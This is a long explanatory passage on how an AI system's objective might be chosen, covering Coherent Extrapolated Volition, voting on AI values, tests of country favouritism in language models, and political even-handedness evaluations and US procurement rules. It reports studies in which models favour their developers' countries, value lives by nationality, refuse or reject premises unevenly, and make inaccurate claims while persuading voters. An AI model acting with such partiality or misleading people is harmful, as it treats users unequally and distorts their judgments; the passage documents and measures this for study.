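The veil of ignorance removes information about who people are, whereas *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes adding information. A superintelligent AI system would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, and his volition is box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a better person. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

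In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI system would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive and act where the results agree. A strong wish held by 10% of people could block a weak and confused one held by 60%, so the procedure isn't a majority vote. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, since the first result of the extrapolation might be to replace the procedure with a better one.

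One of his aims was to give nobody a motive to fight over the first such system. He imagines terrorists building it and asks what he could advise them to do. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, so he looks for advice that anyone could follow, which is to distrust their present beliefs and include the whole world in the extrapolation. He then follows this advice himself. Each side can accept the procedure because each expects that better-informed people would agree with its own views.

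Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, compares people who agree on a procedure for choosing the objective to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the same experimental method. It concedes that agreeing is easier before anyone knows the answer. The two sides can't both be right about what better-informed people would think, so one of them may regret the agreement once the system starts to act.

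#### Whose volition counts

Arbital would extrapolate the volitions of all living humans, but not those of animals or the dead. It argues that if people would want to protect animals after thinking about it, extrapolating human volitions will protect them anyway. It also argues that animals can't withdraw their political support from the project. Young children and remote tribes can't either, but Arbital includes them, mainly because ignoring powerless people would be wrong, and that reason might apply to animals too.

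A reader's comment on the article lists other rules, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. The reader also doubts that equal weights would prevent conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to resist.

Arbital also considers the possibility that 90% of people, even when fully informed, would approve of enslaving artificial beings. It suggests letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors accept or reject the result. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives those contributors a veto that nobody else has.

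A small minority can distort the result if the system settles disagreements by bargaining. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in a version of bargaining in which a randomly chosen person rules if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If the others value a good future at 1 and hell at −100, their expected value when talks fail is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would accept almost any deal that avoids hell, including one that gives the 1% control of all resources. As with the Nash product, what happens when talks fail determines the result.

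#### Whether the wishes converge

Arbital proposes that the system leave alone matters on which people disagree. It should stop people from being killed, because nearly everyone wants that, but let them choose their own pizza toppings. If people's wishes seem to have nothing in common, the designers should suspect a mistake in their method.

This works for pizza because one person's topping doesn't affect another's, but one group's use of land or energy can affect other groups. If one group wants a forest left wild and another wants to build a city there, a system that does nothing leaves the forest wild, as the first group wants.

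Yudkowsky also accepts that different stable results might follow from how the programmers define extrapolation, and writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He wouldn't mind which result came about as long as it was a good place to live, but people who expected to do worse under one definition than another would have a reason to fight over the choice of definition.

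Yudkowsky still likes the idea but doesn't regard agreement on it as urgent. In 2004 he wrote that deciding what such a system should aim for was not the first problem to solve. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, calls the topic mostly a distraction at present because preventing AI from killing everyone is more urgent.

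### The case for a vote

People can already vote on an AI system's objective, whereas nobody can yet calculate an extrapolated volition. Gabriel thinks voting adds legitimacy because it shows that people have endorsed the principles, not merely that they would have good reason to. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines what a vote could justify compared with leaving the choice to ethics experts.

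One argument for voting is that it produces better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this when voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which many supporters of voting doubt about moral questions.

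Their other argument concerns coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to order meat because of values its developer chose. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the developer is restricting what people can eat and needs to justify doing so. Since people disagree about the ethics of eating meat, the developer can't justify the restriction simply by saying its values are correct, but a fair vote might justify it.

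This suggests that competition between differently designed assistants could partly replace a vote. It can't do so for a public system that allocates hospital beds, because patients can't choose a different one. The argument for choosing an objective democratically is therefore strongest for the systems that most need an objective for dividing benefits among people.

Asking the public to rate answers or contribute training data isn't enough to make a system democratic. Steingrüber and Baum point out that these methods put values into a system but don't determine who should choose those values. A developer can use the same methods whether the values come from a national vote or a small group of philosophers.

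### Disputes about the rules of the vote

Suppose 100 people vote on whether an AI system should maximise the sum, the Nash product or the welfare of the worst-off.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
| 35 | Worst-off | Nash product | Sum |
| 25 | Nash product | Worst-off | Sum |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the system maximises the sum. In a run-off between the top two options, the worst-off rule beats the sum by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, the Nash product wins, by 60 to 40 and 65 to 35. If a change requires a two-thirds majority, the system keeps whichever rule it already uses.

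Each group has a reason to support the voting method that selects its favourite, so a vote on the method could split in the same way. Gabriel recognises this risk of regress. Steingrüber and Baum call it a bootstrapping problem, because even a free and equal vote assumes values that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. They also worry that a process everyone accepts may produce only the principles everyone shares, which would be too few to guide the system.

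The question put to voters matters as much as how their votes are counted. In one of Manski's examples, a treatment works better for some groups of patients than for others, so a policy can treat every group at the same rate or make their health equal, but not both. A public vote for "equal treatment" would not show which of these the voters wanted.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, found a similar effect when they turned public input into a constitution for an AI model. They used people's explanations of why they preferred one chatbot answer to another, and people's general statements of what principles AI should follow. The explanations mostly concerned direct and helpful answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. One likely reason is that current chatbots seldom give dangerous answers, so people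 comparing answers have little cause to mention danger.

Condensing the input involves further choices. Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn people's statements into principles, then grouped similar principles and summarised each group. For the general statements, they grouped the principles in a way meant to keep different sets of values represented. They then favoured the summaries closest to the centre of all the views, as a rough substitute for consensus. This makes an unusual concern more likely to be dropped, even if it matters greatly to the people who raised it.

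Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution, both for themselves and for general use, to one that an older method had inferred only from people's choices between answers. This is good evidence that asking people for their reasons helps, but it doesn't show that the people whose concerns were left out of the constitution would accept it.

Voters also approve a text without knowing how an AI system will apply it. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles need interpretation when they conflict or are too broad, or when the facts are unclear. For example, if a patient asks why someone else got a bed, a transparent answer could compromise the other person's privacy. Razeghi adds that a model's choices in such cases often appear only in its answers after deployment, so tests on other texts can miss them.

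Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would therefore focus less on involving the public in training and more on making AI systems accountable to the people they affect. They model this accountability on that of unelected officials. People generally accept a public health officer's decisions if elected bodies oversee the office and the officer can give reasons that others can challenge. Similarly, if an AI system refused a patient a bed, the patient could demand its reasons and appeal, even without having voted on its objective. But the people hearing the appeal would still need a standard for judging those reasons, and a patient who rejects that standard would have grounds to reject the verdict too.

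## Tests of whether AI models favour particular countries

Even if everyone accepted an AI system's objective, the trained model might not follow it. Favouritism between countries is relatively easy to check, because researchers can change a country's name in a question and keep everything else the same. If the name doesn't affect the right answer, an impartial model should give the same answer, much as anonymity requires a score to stay the same when people swap places. Four kinds of test use this idea.

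| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Sign of partiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice in a matched scenario | Which country plays which part | The story and the question | One country gets the better verdict in either part |
| Role swap in a written analysis | Which country is the aggressor and which the target | The legal facts, date and place names | The two analyses differ in substance |
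| Competing national accounts | Which country's name each account carries | The event and the text of both accounts | The verdict follows the name |
| Trade-offs between lives | The nationality of the people saved | The danger they face | One life in one country counts as several in another |

All four tests depend on the country's name being irrelevant, which isn't always true. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) finds that models set different compensation for a one-hour delay depending on the country. Wages and the costs of a delay vary, so some difference is reasonable, but paying people unequally for the same lost hour can seem unfair. Economists had the same dispute about the value of a life in cost-benefit analysis.

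### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into a chat model through post-training on example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested both versions of seven models to find out which stage produces country bias. They asked about 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

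In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model must answer A or B to say which country acted more justifiably. The score is the log odds, $\ln(P_A/P_B)$, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 3 means about 20 to 1.

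Bladon and Bent averaged the results over both orders of the countries to cancel out any bias towards option A. They also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should reverse its answer to this question, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers usually reversed. The table shows the English-language scores for China for the four Chinese developers.

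| Model and developer | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | **+2.91** |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China. The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, all moved away from it, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven laboratories thus shifted their models towards their own country or region. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%.

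The Western models moved in the "direction of the developer" only in that they became less favourable to China. Mistral is French, but its chat model also disfavoured France when asked in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when asked in French (+0.45).

Alibaba's Qwen chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1, but the base model it was built on showed no significant preference about China, even though it learned mainly from Chinese-language text. Both versions share the same original training, so the difference must come from what Alibaba did afterwards, and the likely sources are its choices of example answers, ratings and safety rules. Qwen is therefore a counterexample to many researchers' assumption that models absorb country bias from the text they learn to predict.

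The comparison can't show which of these choices mattered, because the companies don't publish enough about them. It also can't show intent, since training a model to be helpful or to refuse harmful requests could change which countries it favours as a side effect. The base models may also have had preferences that appeared only once post-training taught them to answer questions. Zhipu's base model behaved so differently from the rest that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on some instructions, and they leave it out of their claim that base models are close to neutral. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

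Qwen's preference doesn't depend on facts about China. When Bladon and Bent tested the models on eight invented countries, Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, highest and Bretherland, which sounds English, lowest. Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. So a developer couldn't remove the bias just by correcting what a model has learned about real countries.

### The same conflict with the roles reversed

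*Poli-Bias* uses written answers rather than multiple-choice ones, because people who ask a chatbot about a war usually want an explanation. Its 61 scenarios describe war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law, set in the future so that they can't match real events. A model classifies the act, rates its severity, or defends one of the two sides. It answers once with Russia attacking Ukraine, for example, and once with the roles reversed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scores each pair of answers from 0 to 3 for inconsistency in each of five respects (wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame), for a maximum total of 15.

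Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the study compares pairs of countries in conflict or tension with control pairs, which are either fictional or have had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Across 5,600 pairs of prompts, all seven models treated the rival countries less consistently than the control pairs. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

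| Model | Rival countries | Control pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 4.96 | 2.85 | **2.11** |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's inconsistency is unrelated to which countries are rivals, although the first column alone makes it look more biased than the larger Qwen model. Even rewording the opening sentence changes models' answers. Swapping the countries added an average of 1.24 points to that effect for rival countries and 0.57 points for control pairs.

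Some of the unequal treatment occurs before any analysis begins. In 22.3% of rival pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country and accepted it for the other. Leaving out pairs with refusals lowers its score from 4.96 to 3.56, and leaving out those with rejected premises lowers it to 3.27. Telling the model to accept the premise also made it more consistent, which suggests that it treats some attacks as more plausible than others. That would be sensible in a forecast, but in a legal analysis that takes the facts as given, it means that only one of the two countries gets a defence.

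Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. OpenAI's larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest score for rival countries, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions, which is equal treatment but gives the user little help.

The total measures how much the two answers differ, not which country benefits. Both Qwen3.5 models were much less consistent when China was one of the countries, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. The difference was at most 0.55 points for every other model, including the one from MiniMax, which is also a Chinese company. This fits Bladon and Bent's finding that models from Chinese laboratories don't all have the same bias.

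A language model that grades bias could itself be biased. Hiding the country names from Claude, the grader, hardly changed its scores, and a second grader from another company ranked the models in nearly the same order. But Claude agreed with two human graders less than they agreed with each other, so the averages are more reliable than the score for any single pair.

### Competing national accounts and requests for neutrality

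Accounts of the same past event also differ between countries. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) covers 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, it gives a neutral description and two opposing national accounts. Four models could choose either account, call both equally correct, or reject both. The table shows the models' choices for events involving the United States and China when the accounts had no country labels.

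| Model | American account | Chinese account | Equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | **81%** | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Sber, Russia) | **71%** | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 31% | 21% | **38%** | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 29% | 24% | **43%** | 5% |

These figures are harder to interpret than a role swap, because the two accounts make different claims and one may be more accurate. The researchers therefore put each country's name on the other's account and left the text unchanged. With the names swapped, GPT-4o-mini rejected both accounts 43% of the time, which it had never done with the original names, and Qwen rejected both 67% of the time. The names clearly affect the models' answers, but the models may be reacting to the mismatch, since a text that defends China's conduct looks wrong as an American position.

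Asking the models to be neutral had little effect. When Salnikov and colleagues told them to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American account rose from 81% to 83%, a difference of one answer in 42, and GigaChat's fell from 71% to 67%. But telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time, so they can follow instructions about which side to take. The request for neutrality may have had little effect because a model has no way to tell which of its answers are biased.

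Bladon and Bent had somewhat more success with Qwen, which they told to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its score for China on the question about justified conduct fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which reduces the odds from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. On the question about unjustified conduct, the score shrank by only 36%. Operators can expect some improvement from such an instruction but shouldn't rely on it.

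### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed test compares lives directly. In *Utility Engineering*, researchers repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, such as one in which some number of people from a given country survive a terminal illness. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

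$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then found the averages and variances that best matched the model's choices. For each country, they fitted a curve to the averages for different numbers of people:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, $a$ shows how strongly the model responds to numbers, and $b$ is the utility of saving one person. To get an exchange rate, one finds the numbers of lives in two countries that have equal utility. If $a$ is the same for both, the number of American lives that match one Japanese life is

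$$e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten. If $a$ differs between the countries, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 2.3$ for Japan, and $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0$ for the United States, one Japanese life is valued the same as about 6.8 American lives, and 100 Japanese lives the same as about 315, or 3.2 each.

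A small preference can also produce a large exchange rate when a model's choices depend little on quantity. Suppose the gap between the two values of $b$ is 0.23 and the variances add up to 1. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time. This preference gives an exchange rate of about 1.3 if $a$ is 1, but about ten if $a$ is 0.1, since a lower $a$ means that the number of lives has less effect on the model's choices.

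The results also depend on the question's wording. The original wording did not specify that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. A critic reran the published code with both the original wording and a version that specified who would be saved and who would die under each option. The original wording gave a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life, and the explicit version gave 1.7. One of the original researchers replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world, and that the rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. In another test, which included a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently rated lives equally regardless of nationality.

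These results make it hard to defend the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten Americans for one Japanese person. Preferring one piece of news to another doesn't imply a willingness to let anyone die. The evidence supports the ranking of countries better than the size of the gaps between them, since Americans still counted for less under the explicit wording.

*Utility Engineering* also tested a remedy by training a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. But the simulated citizens were all American, so the method would need a different assembly to make a model impartial between countries.

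### An objective or a habit of answering

*Utility Engineering* treats these choices as signs of a value system that guides what models do. A single utility function predicts most of a large model's choices, and the fit improves as models get larger. The pattern also held when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

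But those checks changed only the form of the question. Trhlik and colleagues also changed the task, which had a much larger effect on how models ranked 15 countries for qualities such as culture and democracy. With one Llama model, rephrasing the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, while changing the writing task did so in 37%. All five models ranked poorer countries relatively higher when writing a video script and richer ones relatively higher when answering a bare question. The bare question is one context among many, although most tests treat it as neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model the least, so the effect may grow as models become more capable.

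The favoured country also changes from test to test. GPT-4o valued American lives less than Japanese ones, yet its smaller version usually preferred American accounts of history. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over the United States in Bladon and Bent's scenarios, while a larger version chose American accounts slightly more often than Chinese ones. When Bladon and Bent let the smaller Qwen model explain its reasoning before choosing, its final answers split almost evenly for and against China. The same change made the answers of Google's Gemma much less favourable to China. These results should agree more closely if each model had one stable objective that ranked countries.

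*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models. It first fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted about 93% of the models' further choices about countries. It then entered the models in imaginary writing competitions where, if a model's text won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they could improve.

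This is good evidence that the models weren't working towards the outcomes they ranked highly. It is weaker evidence of how they would divide benefits, because a biased official can favour applicants from one country without working harder when offered a prize. Giving advice is closer to dividing benefits, and Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that five leading models gave donation advice that followed their stated preferences. By contrast, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they played strategic games than when researchers asked about them directly. Concern about inequality had almost no effect in either setting.

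This evidence suggests that forced choices mostly reveal habits of answering, which can be consistent within one kind of task and change in another. Current models are therefore unlikely to be secretly pursuing the good of a particular country. This is less reassuring when an AI system's job is to answer such questions, because a habit of ranking one nationality lower would affect every case it handles. A health ministry could check for this habit by swapping nationalities in its own patient files and comparing the system's decisions. It would learn more from this than from an exchange rate based on a general questionnaire.

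## Tests of political even-handedness and the rules that demand it

Developers test political even-handedness by comparing how good a model's answers are when it is asked to argue opposing sides. An essay for gun control has to make different arguments from an essay against it, so a difference between the two doesn't by itself suggest bias, as it would if changing the nationality in a patient's file changed the recommended treatment. Anthropic and OpenAI both published scores from political tests of this kind in late 2025, and US agencies can now ask for such results when they buy a language model.

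### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria.

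- Even-handedness: both answers should be equally helpful, with similar depth and similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: an answer should acknowledge the other side, for instance through caveats.
- Refusals: the model should not decline the request.

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge the other side |
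|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | **97%** | under 31% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | **46%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% |

Gemini scored highest on even-handedness, the main measure, but acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama, which scored lowest. A model can therefore score well by writing two equally one-sided essays, one for each side. That suits users who ask for a persuasive essay, but not those who want help making up their minds.

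Anthropic regards the top four models as about equally even-handed. It tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a substantial difference, so the comparison may favor its own models.

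These scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Mythos 5.1, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% for that model without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from humorous stories with a political message and from requests to convince the user of a position. A score of 98.3% is equivalent to failing about 23 of the 1,350 pairs, so the test can show little further difference between good models.

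### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question, through a neutral one, to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, one question refers to "racist border militarization" and another claims that the country is being invaded. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

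- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, two of its older models, and bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for earlier models. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification.

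Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can disagree about the same model. A chatbot might tell liberals that liberal policies are best and tell conservatives, just as enthusiastically, that conservative policies are best. Anthropic's grader could rate these paired answers as even-handed, while OpenAI's grader would mark down every answer.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures behaviours such as sounding opinionated or echoing angry language. OpenAI reasonably defends its list of five faults by saying that bias lies in what someone emphasises or leaves out as well as in what they believe. But four of the five concern how the model treats the user or presents itself, and a calm, impersonal answer can still favour one side through its choice of facts.

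OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people who discuss politics with ChatGPT get biased responses.

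### Models as graders

Both companies use their own models to grade the answers. To check the results, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But most pairs pass, so graders can often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

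The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer was polite but empty, such as a remark that the issue was complex. It also passed pairs where both answers were helpful but one was clearer and more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but applied different standards of equal treatment, so part of Llama's low score reflects Claude's stricter standard. That standard seems better, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a platitude has not received equal help.

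Agreement between graders also can't reveal a bias they share. In the experiment on approval by opposing sides, liberals approved of ordinary GPT answers more than conservatives did. That study used a later model and different questions, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's scores. But it shows why a developer should also ask people on both sides whether they approve of the answers.

### Whose two sides

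Someone has to choose the pairs in a paired test. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties, and Anthropic concentrated on current debates in the United States. A pair made up of the two parties' health policies leaves out a socialist who rejects both. Anthropic also gives every topic the same weight, however much voters care about it, and grades only single answers to short requests. It acknowledges these limits and accepts that other measures might give quite different results. OpenAI reports early evidence that the same five faults appear in other regions. That supports using the list of faults abroad, but researchers would still have to work out which views to balance there.

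Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a test based on Sweden's multiparty 2026 election. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools. They classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, then compared them with the parties' positions. As a group, the models did not favour any one party, and GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts. The models often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender.

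The political centre is a position like any other, as Fisher and colleagues argue. On some issues, the Swedish centre would be well to one side of the American debate. GPT's balanced texts are better evidence of neutrality than an average position in the centre, because a model can also reach that average by siding with one party on taxes and another on schools.

### Equal treatment and unequal evidence

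In some of Anthropic's prompts, users ask what research supports a claim, and the grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence. If 30 good studies find that a policy raises employment and three find that it lowers employment, an accurate model will give one user a stronger case than the other and may lose points for it. It could raise its score by overstating the three studies or leaving out some of the 30. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions research finding that models focused on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side.

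Both companies try to allow for this. Anthropic tells Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate views exist. These limits are sensible, but someone has to decide which questions are settled, and people who disagree with that decision may see it as the real bias. The scores are most informative for persuasive essays, where both users have asked for advocacy. For questions about evidence, developers need to check separately whether each answer is true.

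### Forced votes

A model that writes equally good essays for two parties may still pick one party more often when users demand a choice. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

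The models' choices depended little on local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. This isn't a fault in itself, since a good candidate can be unpopular. But the question didn't include the voter's priorities, so if a model's answers were nearly uniform, the priorities came from the model.

OpenAI replied that the researchers used its developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The study's wording also ruled out the most neutral response, which is to compare the candidates and leave the choice to the voter. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but it is more relevant to companies that build voting guides on these models through the same interface.

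The models also searched the web. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. OpenAI's 2025 test excludes web search, so it would miss bias from the choice of sources.

### Whether conversations change votes

Even-handedness scores measure a model's answers, not their effect on readers. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) measured that effect before the 2024 presidential election by having 935 registered American voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although nobody had asked the models to persuade anyone.

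Later experiments gave models a side to argue. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about ten points. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

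The gap between 3.9 and 1.5 points could mean that the models argued better for Harris, that they had stronger material, or that Trump's voters were easier to move. Only the first would be model bias. Potter's result is also hard to interpret because, as Stray argues, a shift alone doesn't prove bias. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the models' answers were accurate and complete, and by adding a comparison group that reads a text both campaigns accept as fair.

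A model that changes nobody's views can still be biased, for example if it gives one-sided answers to people who have already decided. A model can also be persuasive because it misleads. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

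### The American standard

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. That December the budget office's director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the order's two principles and explains how to apply the order.

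Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

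The rule for developers is close to what Rawls called neutral aims, because it forbids deliberate slant but not accidental slant. It also allows a partisan model that is open about its politics. An agency can rarely observe a developer's intentions, so the memorandum relies on disclosure. A vendor must provide at least four things:

1. a policy on acceptable uses
2. a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes training, risks and test scores
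3. guidance for users
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. The memorandum sets no passing score. It advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Agencies had to update their procedures by March 11, 2026, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

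### How agencies have applied it

Agencies have turned the same principles into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a strict clause, issued in May, that by default bars a system from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias, retest every year and fix problems at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment.

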